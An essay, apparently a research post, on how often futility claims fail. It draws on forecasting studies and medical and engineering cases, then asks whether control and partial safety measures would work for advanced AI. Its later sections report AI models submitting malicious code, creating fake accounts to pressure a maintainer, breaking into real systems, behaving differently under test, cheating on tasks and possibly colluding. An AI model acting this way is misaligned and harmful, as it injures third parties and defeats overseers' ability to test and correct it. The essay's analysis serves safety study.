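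One protection against hindsight is to use only the evidence that people had at the time, as Ruth Gilbert and colleagues did when they pooled the early studies of cot death. But doctors in 1970 did not routinely combine studies this way, so the danger was harder to see then than it seems now.

The worst failures would leave nobody to record them. Suppose a civilisation faces ten dangers in turn. Its chance of surviving all ten is about 90% if each has a 1% chance of killing everyone, but only about 0.1% if each has a 50% chance. In either case, any historians alive afterwards will see ten survivals. They can study near misses and disasters that killed only some people, but they then have to argue that these resemble the ones that would kill everyone.

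### How often does the "impossible" happen?

Tetlock's research is the closest to systematic data. Between 1984 and 2004 he asked 284 experts in fields such as political science and economics to predict future events. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, holding steady or gaining strength at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each on a scale from 0 to 10.

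A New York Times review of *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that about 15% of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, while about 27% of their "sure things" did not. David Epstein's article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) gives the same 15% for events that experts called "impossible or nearly impossible". The 15% may therefore include some events that experts thought very unlikely but not impossible.

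The coarse scale probably explains part of the error. Someone who thought an outcome had a 4% chance had to round it to zero or 10%. But if people rounded to zero only when they thought the chance was 5% or less, at most about 5% of the events they rated zero should have happened.

On the other hand, the experts did better than chance. An outcome picked at random from three would happen a third of the time, and the outcomes they dismissed happened less than half as often as that. They were right about 85% of the time, which is accurate enough to justify calling an outcome unlikely, but not impossible.

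The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), objected that this sample was itself biased. Tetlock avoided questions that the experts would find dumb, which left out most of what they all agreed on. If he had doubled the number of dismissed outcomes by adding absurd ones, and none of those had happened, the 15% would have fallen to 7.5%. Caplan concluded that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, which is weak evidence about the core findings of their fields.

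Most of the questions were also about what would happen in politics or the economy within a few years, whereas a futility claim is about what people could achieve if they tried, sometimes over decades. There is no reason to expect the same 15% for claims about infections or missiles.

Some experts were also much quicker than others to call something impossible. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe experts who tended to apply one big idea to everything. These experts were far more likely to call something "certain" or "impossible", and their forecasts were worse than random guessing. Experts who drew on many ideas and were more willing to say "maybe" did somewhat better than chance.

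A later forecasting tournament, run from 2011 to 2015, provides a partial check. Its questions were again hard, because the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The tournament used the *Brier score*, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. *Confidence And Accuracy Over Time supplemental analyses* (2016) looked at 2,663 instances in which a forecaster gave only probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 on a question. Their average score was 0.33, slightly better than the 0.38 for everyone else. Since each of these forecasts must score either 0 or 2, about one in six was wrong, even though the forecasters had expressed complete certainty.

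Tetlock has complained about how others use his work. He had found that experts did little better than guessing on many of his questions, but in *Superforecasting* he wrote that the apparent meaning of his work "was mutating" as word spread, until the finding seemed to cover all of them. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said that treating his book as a reason to ignore experts on Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous" misreading.

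People who distrust impossibility claims often quote the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. His first law, from *Profiles of the Future* (1962), is that an eminent old scientist who calls something possible is nearly always right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reproduces the chapter in which Clarke calls this a "fact of observation" and uses Rutherford as his example.

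Clarke did not count how often elderly scientists were right, and starting from famous mistakes can make mistakes look more common than they are. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* describes his laws only as guidelines. Tetlock's 15% is much lower than "very probably wrong" implies, but he studied political experts, not elderly scientists, so his figure does not refute Clarke.

### Futility claims that protect themselves

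The opposite bias arises when people believe a futility claim and stop trying, so the claim persists untested. For example, American nuclear companies saw little point in research on melted cores, and many donors expected AIDS treatment to fail in Africa. Hospitals provide better evidence because doctors make similar decisions about many patients and record what happens.

Babies born at 22 weeks of pregnancy, about 18 weeks early, die within hours without intensive care. American medical bodies used to advise against providing it. According to *Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Resource Use for Infants at 22 Weeks' Gestation*, guidance updated between 2014 and 2016 supported treatment if the family wanted it. Some hospitals still never treated these babies, while others treated nearly all. About 30% of treated babies survived to leave hospital.

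In 2015 Matthew Rysavy and colleagues compared 24 American hospitals. About 5% of all babies born at 22 weeks survived, but 23% of those who received active treatment did. Differences in how often hospitals treated babies accounted for most of the variation in their survival rates at 22 and 23 weeks.

England and Wales changed their guidance in 2019 to allow more treatment at 22 weeks. *Effect of national guidance on survival for babies born at 22 weeks’ gestation* compares births before and after the change:

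| | 2018–19 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Babies who survived to leave neonatal care | 13 | 39 |
| Survival among all live births | 4% | 12% |
| Survival among babies given survival-focused care | 22% | 21% |
| Babies who died in neonatal units | 26 | 95 |

The survival rate among treated babies hardly changed, so the extra survivors came from treating about three times as many babies. If a doctor had told parents in 2018 that only 4% of such babies survived, that figure would have covered mostly babies whom doctors had not tried to save.

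But we cannot assume that the untreated babies would have done as well as the treated ones. Doctors are more likely to treat babies who are heavier or in better condition, and this *confounding* makes treatment look more effective than it is. California's figures suggest how much this might matter. *Resuscitation, survival and morbidity of extremely preterm infants in California 2011–2019* reports that doctors actively resuscitated 13% of 22-week babies in 2011–14 and 20% in 2015–19. Survival among resuscitated babies fell from 40% to 29%, which could be chance but would also be expected if doctors had begun treating weaker babies. Survival among all babies born at 22 weeks barely rose, from 5.3% to 5.9%.

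Regional differences help check for confounding. *Association of Active Postnatal Care With Infant Survival Among Periviable Infants* found that survival at 22 weeks ranged from 8% to 28% across American regions and tended to be higher where doctors treated more babies. If the regions that treated more babies had better hospitals or healthier mothers, their babies should also have done better at 24 and 25 weeks, when nearly all babies get treatment. The study found no such link at those ages.

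Treatment does not always work. *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants* reports that no baby born at 22 weeks in the Australian state of New South Wales survived, even with active treatment. *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates* reports that 63% of resuscitated babies survived in Japan. The same review puts American survival in 2022 at 36%, but survival without disability at only 6%. In England and Wales, 69 more babies died in neonatal units after the change and 26 more survived. Parents and doctors can reasonably decide that treatment likely to prolong a baby's dying is not worthwhile, even if they do not believe it is hopeless.

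### Pessimism after a brain haemorrhage

Doctors often have to decide within a day or two how aggressively to treat a severe brain haemorrhage. Suppose that 30 out of 100 patients would survive with full treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from 80 of the 100 because they expect them to die, and all 80 do. If 30% of the other 20 survive, the hospital records six survivors and 94 deaths. Doctors elsewhere read that 94% of such patients die, so they withdraw life support even sooner.

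Becker, Baxter and colleagues (2001) warned in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* that withdrawing support was distorting the statistical models doctors used to predict survival. They found that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of how patients did, and that some patients in groups with a supposedly poor outlook recovered reasonably well after aggressive treatment.

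In a later study, doctors gave patients with severe haemorrhages full support for the first five days, without *do-not-resuscitate orders*, which tell staff not to attempt revival if the heart stops. *Treatment of intracerebral hemorrhage* reports that 20% of these patients died within 30 days, compared with the 50% that a standard scoring system had predicted. After 90 days, 30% could at least walk without help.

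The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the study had no control group and excluded many patients. According to UMEM Educational Pearls, an emergency medicine site at the University of Maryland, only 109 of 417 severe patients took part, and 148 had a do-not-resuscitate order before the fifth day. Those 148 were probably sicker or had less hope of recovery. If all of them would have died anyway, the death rate among them and the 109 participants combined would have been about 66%. That assumption is extreme, and the scoring system would probably have predicted more deaths in the combined group too, but the calculation shows how much the death rate depends on which patients were excluded.

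British evidence points the same way as the five-day study. In *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) examined a hospital that had introduced a standard package of early care. Survival improved markedly, and the improvement was linked to fewer do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours. The package also changed several other things, so the drop in orders may not explain all of the improvement.

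Some doctors think pessimism is often justified. *Mechanical Ventilation for Comatose Patients with Inoperative Acute Intracerebral Hemorrhage* argues that an ageing society with limited medical resources, such as Japan's, has to recognise when treatment is futile. It also cites evidence that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders do not fare badly if they still receive proper care. This suggests that the orders do harm when staff take them as permission to provide less care in general.

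So some futility claims that appear to have held up may never have had a fair test. In the invented example, 80 of the 100 claims survived. If ten of those would have failed if anyone had tried to mitigate the failure, the real error rate is 30%, not 20%. Untested claims therefore make the error rate look too low, while the fame of overturned claims makes it look too high. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so we cannot assume they cancel out.

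### When people trust a safeguard too much

Correcting for excessive pessimism can also go wrong, because people who trust a safeguard may stop looking for its faults. The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer with radiation. Earlier models had separate electrical and mechanical devices to stop the beam if the settings were unsafe. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The company's 1983 safety analysis did not consider software errors.

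Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993. When hospitals reported injuries, the company repeatedly replied that the machine could not have caused them. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, engineers found nothing wrong and the hospital put the machine back into use. Four days later it gave another patient a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then worked out how to reproduce the fault, which occurred when someone corrected the settings quickly.

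The older Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its separate safety devices caught it, and the only result was some blown fuses. The software had looked reliable through years of safe operation because those devices hid its faults.

An experiment can also give false reassurance if people generalize too far from its result. The blog post *Don't Worry* describes a 1940 *Scientific American* article about fears that a nuclear chain reaction might blow up New York. French physicists had found that the reaction died out because the neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms. They warned that this might hold only for their experiment, but the article reported that most scientists thought it very likely held in general. Other physicists then slowed the neutrons down, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. A claim that something can't go wrong is also a claim of impossibility,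 so anyone who believes Clarke's law should distrust it as much as a claim that nothing can be done.

### What would a fair sample look like?

A fair test would use claims that researchers had collected before anyone knew the outcomes. They might take every futility claim in the reports that health and engineering bodies publish in a given year. For each claim they would need to record:

- the exact words and who wrote them;
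- the harm and the remedies that the claim rules out;
- a deadline, and how large a reduction in harm would refute it;
- later, whether anyone seriously tried.

Without the last item, an untested claim would look the same as one that survived a determined effort to overturn it.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) shows that such patience can produce useful evidence. Tetlock recorded forecasts in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1997 he also recorded forecasts about which borders would change. In 2022 the team scored the 25-year forecasts. Specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The team admits that the study was small and that the forecasters had little time to think, but nobody could have chosen the questions to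 fit the answers, because the forecasts were recorded before the outcomes were known.

Gardner and Tetlock suggest that people on both sides of a policy debate should state in advance what results they expect and when they would admit they were wrong. That would help with futility claims, because otherwise a critic can always wait to see how much harm is reduced and then call the reduction too small to notice.

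Researchers who don't want to wait 25 years could use archives. They would choose a set of documents by date and type before looking up any outcomes, then have one group extract the claims and another judge what happened. They would need many claims, because if events had overturned 20 out of 100, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Each field would also need its own sample, since claims about infections may fail at a different rate from claims about missiles.

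A writer on an online forum has called for a related dataset of past warnings that a new technology would cause a catastrophe, including details such as whether the people giving the warning had worked on the technology. Such warnings are hard to score because a good one can prevent the event it predicts. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored only the last two digits of the year. They spent years fixing the problem, and little went wrong. If a dataset recorded only what happened that day, the warning would look like a false alarm.

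## Do the lessons carry over to advanced AI?

We cannot use the historical cases to work out how often futility claims are wrong. But we can ask what helped people to reduce the harm in each case, and whether advanced AI offers the same advantages. Six features seem to matter most:

- *Repeated attempts:* if a measure fails, people can try again.
- *Early visible failure:* smaller failures come first, and people notice them.
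- *Value in partial reduction:* removing half of the harm is worth about half as much as removing all of it.
- *Adaptive threat:* the source of harm changes its behaviour in response to the defence. Unlike the other five, this feature makes mitigation harder.
- *Time to respond:* people can act between the first sign of trouble and the worst of the harm.
- *Survivors able to learn:* somebody is left to find out what went wrong.

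The scores below are rough judgements, and other people might reasonably change some of them.

| Case | Repeated attempts | Early visible failure | Value in partial reduction | Adaptive threat | Time to respond | Survivors able to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor meltdowns | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Seconds to days | Yes |
| Car crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Under a second | Yes |
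| Fuel-tank explosions | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| Central-line infections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slowly | Days | Yes |
| Cot deaths | Yes | Only in statistics | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 10–14 days | Yes |
| AIDS | Yes | Often hidden | Yes | By resistance | Years | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Partly | Yes | By mutation | About 5 days | Yes |
| Submarines, 1917–18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deliberately | Months | Yes |
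| Raids with ordinary bombs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deliberately | Minutes per raid | Yes |
| Nuclear missiles | Perhaps not | Only in tests | Some | Deliberately | About half an hour | Perhaps few |
| Suicides at bridges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Varies | Yes |
| Computer viruses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deliberately | Minutes to days | Yes |
| Rabies after symptoms | Yes | No | Yes | No | Days | Yes |
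| Prion disease | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No | Months | Yes |
| Malaria | Yes | Yes | Yes | By resistance | Years | Yes |
| Earthquakes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Seconds | Yes |
| AI systems in 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Days to months | Yes |
| A misaligned superintelligence | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Deliberately | Unknown | Perhaps none |

In almost every historical case, somebody survived to learn from the failures and try again. This let people keep looking for a remedy, but it did not guarantee that they would find one. For example, there is still no reliable rabies cure or earthquake forecast.

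A short warning matters less when safeguards are in place beforehand. A car crash is over in a fraction of a second and a cot death gives no warning, but collapsible steering columns and putting babies to sleep on their backs still prevent deaths.

Deliberate opponents are harder to defend against. Convoys and antivirus software kept working only because defenders survived their failures and could keep making improvements. Defenders against nuclear missiles also face a deliberate opponent but would have little chance of a second try, and the sceptics have been right about missile defence so far. Of the cases in the table, nuclear missiles look most like a misaligned superintelligence. But this is only one comparison, and it is imperfect because developers can study and retrain an AI system before they rely on it, whereas nobody can take apart an enemy's missiles before a war.

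### What happened with AI systems in 2026

Developers can still try again after today's AI systems fail. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that models had acted against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

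The tests were unusually permissive. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute gave models access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI learned from the failure and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

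AISI's security team noticed the problem within days, but people do not always notice so quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of model behaviour. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, though Claude might overlook some of the same problems that similar models fail to recognise.

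These failures came early, but one stayed hidden for about seven months, so today's AI gets "partly" for early visible failure in the table.

### Are the models adapting to the tests?

When AISI replayed the July scenario in simulations, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, developers have reduced the danger, but if test awareness does, the models might behave worse in real use than the results suggest.

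*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies and recommends that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

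A model can behave differently under test without any long-term plan. This is a weaker form of adaptation than that of a submarine captain, who knew he was at war and chose new tactics. But whether or not a model has a plan, its results on a safety test may not hold outside the test.

Newer models are not always better behaved. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In July, AISI had reported cheating in every one of its cybersecurity evaluations.

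Rates of cheating vary enormously between models. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) covers 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat on its task:

- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% of runs
- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%
- Google's Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%
- Grok 4.7: 50.9%
- Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8%

One of the two Google models cheats nearly eight times as often as the other, so the rate can differ between systems that one company builds with present methods. Developers can probably reduce it a great deal. But cheating on a task is much less serious than trying to take power, and a low rate of cheating does not establish a low rate of attempts to take power. Even a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would cheat about 8,000 times in a million runs.

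### Is the risk low because the safeguards work?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low. It considers such harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is severe, undetected and affects a model's behaviour generally. It also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

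METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to training in good behaviour, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

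If today's AI systems cause little harm mainly because they are not capable enough, their record is weak evidence that the same safeguards would hold against stronger systems. Similarly, if a reactor has never melted down because it runs at low power, its record is little evidence that its containment building would work in a meltdown.

The limits on capability may also be loosening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the risk that AI systems could speed up AI research. METR, which had much more access to private information for this review, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

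Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents. This suggests that competing companies sometimes respond to a shock, although slowing a training run is a much smaller step than halting development.

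Paul Christiano had criticised Yudkowsky for underrating what people can learn from weaker systems, but in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's judgement, but it shows that someone can believe experiments teach us something and still think that people are learning too slowly.

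### Why the scores for a superintelligence are disputed

If Yudkowsky is right that people will get only a single attempt at controlling advanced AI, they could not try again after a failure, and there would be no survivors able to learn from it. Someone who expects many AI systems to improve gradually would be more hopeful, because people might survive the early failures and correct them. The two sides would also disagree about whether there will be visible failures early on. Smaller failures are happening now, but a system that could plan far ahead might avoid any failure that would alert people.

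Partial risk reduction is disputed for a different reason. Halving the risk of extinction would be well worth doing, but a measure that works half the time against a weaker AI might not work at all against a much stronger one.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that ordinary lessons apply to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They recommend *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They want most defences to be outside the AI model, at the places where it could do harm.

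Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is deceptive emails. A model can be asked to write a persuasive email with no indication of whether the user is a marketer or a thief. But email filters, safer web browsers and staff training can stop many fraudulent messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that stronger protection for computers and essential services would also help against both criminals and misaligned AI. Collapsible steering columns similarly helped protect drivers whatever caused the crash.

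They also argue that organisations hand over important decisions to AI gradually. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something more important. A system that hides its bad behaviour is harder to deal with, but they see this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and better AI also improves the tools for detecting deception.

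The incidents of 2026 give this argument mixed support. AISI detected the July attacks, changed its tests and studied what had gone wrong. But in the January incident, a configuration mistake let the model reach real systems before anyone had decided to trust it with access to them, and Anthropic did not discover the incident until August. Gradual adoption offers less protection if an AI can reach the outside world by accident.

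Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to help, as it did in other industries where companies once competed by cutting corners on safety. They also think cautious companies sometimes do better in the market. In the American self-driving car industry, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that harm is much harder to trace with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm the recommendation systems cause. They expect some uses of AI to be more like social media in this respect.

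Their strongest objection to relying on *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can build powerful AI, is that one leak or cheaper training method could defeat it. They prefer several defences spread across society, but admit that some of these have a trade-off. For example, releasing models openly would help more people defend themselves, but nobody could recall a model that proved uncontrollable.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can use new AI abilities immediately, without waiting for companies to adopt them. They do not expect the transition to be smooth, and say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Their precedent is the early computer worms, which caused billions of dollars of damage before better software and faster repairs brought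 them under more control. They also concede that governments have mostly failed to invest in resilience, so their approach would still need funding even if it would work.

### Would control work without alignment?

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a detailed reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI might develop. The group agrees that control is useful, particularly while AI systems are close to human ability. In one of its scenarios, a mediocre control system gains enough time for people to survive. But the group doubts that AI will stay close to human ability, and does not expect control to keep working if developers never solve alignment.

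A good password and some care with emails will stop most computer criminals, but not a national intelligence agency determined to reach one particular person. Intelligence agencies also worry about enemies among their own staff, so they check people's loyalty as well as securing their computers. The group thinks a superintelligence would be more like a hostile agency than an ordinary criminal, so people should try to avoid creating one that wants to harm them.

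This is a good reason to work on alignment. But agencies that depend on their employees' loyalty also limit which secrets each employee can see, so that one traitor cannot reveal everything. Control would serve a similar purpose if alignment mostly worked but sometimes failed.

The reply is stronger on AI defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor think powerful AI can strengthen the defence, as it already does when programmers use it to find flaws in software. The AI Futures Project answers that this will not help if the defending AI is misaligned too, because it might make a deal with the AI it is supposed to defend against. Britain's convoys did not face this problem, because their escorts were on Britain's side.

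The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero, and contrast it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are also highly uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project also points out that in early March 2020 some people still considered a severe COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about. This reply seems right about preparation, because not knowing whether a risk is zero doesn't justify acting as if it were.

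But they disagree only partly about control, because each could be right about a different period. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but people remain in charge, and they write that they do not know what comes afterwards. The AI Futures Project accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI remained limited in that way. *AI as Normal Technology* gives good reasons to expect partial measures to help in the world it describes, but it does not establish that they would control a superintelligence.

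The forum essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they never meant "normal" to imply that adapting would be easy, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

### Losing control by degrees

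Most of this debate is about whether people can control an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ask instead whether people can still get what they want. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. Their example is a farmer who controls his fields and has a great harvest, but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

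On their account, someone needs four things to be in control:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting;
- enough power and flexibility to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- helpers and machines whose own goals fit well enough with the main goal.

Control at each level can fail separately and to a different extent. A hospital that lost control of the AI system scheduling its operations might go back to paper and keep treating patients, losing control at a low level but keeping it at a higher one. A company might also keep control of its AI while the people it affects lose control of something they need.

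Better backups would not restore control of the scheduling system, but they would mitigate the loss by helping the hospital keep achieving its main goal. Chin and colleagues add that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that an AI can disrupt people's plans without taking control itself.

However, the scale ends at a complete loss of the ability to set goals, and Chin and colleagues list the group ceasing to exist as one way this could happen. Many harms from AI could be less severe and leave room for recovery, but we can't infer from this whether a superintelligence would stop at one of them.

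### How partial measures add up over 100 deployments

Suppose that every time a company deploys a powerful new AI system, there is a 1% chance of an irreversible failure. Suppose also that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one such failure in 100 deployments is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a safety measure halves the risk of each deployment, this becomes:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The measure prevents a catastrophe in about 24 of every 100 such histories, so it is not futile. But a 39% chance of irreversible failure is still appalling, and the benefit shrinks if the deployments continue, because even a small risk becomes close to certain when it is repeated often enough and never falls. After 500 deployments, the risk is about 99% without the measure and 92% with it.

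The measure lowers the risk of each deployment, so the total risk reaches 63% after 200 deployments instead of 100. A company that felt safer and deployed twice as many systems would cancel out the benefit. This effect was mostly small among drivers in safer cars, but AI companies in a race might respond differently.

Several partial measures can reduce risk much more together than any one of them does alone. If four independent measures each halved a 1% risk per deployment, the risk would fall to about 0.06% per deployment, or roughly 6% over 100 deployments. This is the best argument against dismissing a measure because it is imperfect, but it holds only if the measures fail for different reasons.

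The deployments may not be independent either. If they all use copies of one system that has a 1% chance of being dangerous everywhere and a 99% chance of being safe everywhere, the total risk stays at 1% however many deployments there are. The risk could also change from one deployment to the next.

To keep the total risk below 1% over 100 independent deployments, each deployment would need a risk of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. By the engineers' rule of thumb, being 95% confident of that would take about 30,000 realistic tests with no failures. Such testing would be hard even for an ordinary machine.

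Partial measures can therefore be worthwhile even if they would not be enough forever, but much of their value may come from the time they provide. As with COVID-19 in New Zealand and Hong Kong, that value depends on how people use the time. A control system that held for five years would help a great deal if researchers used those years to find a reliable way to align stronger systems, but much less if companies only used them to build those systems.
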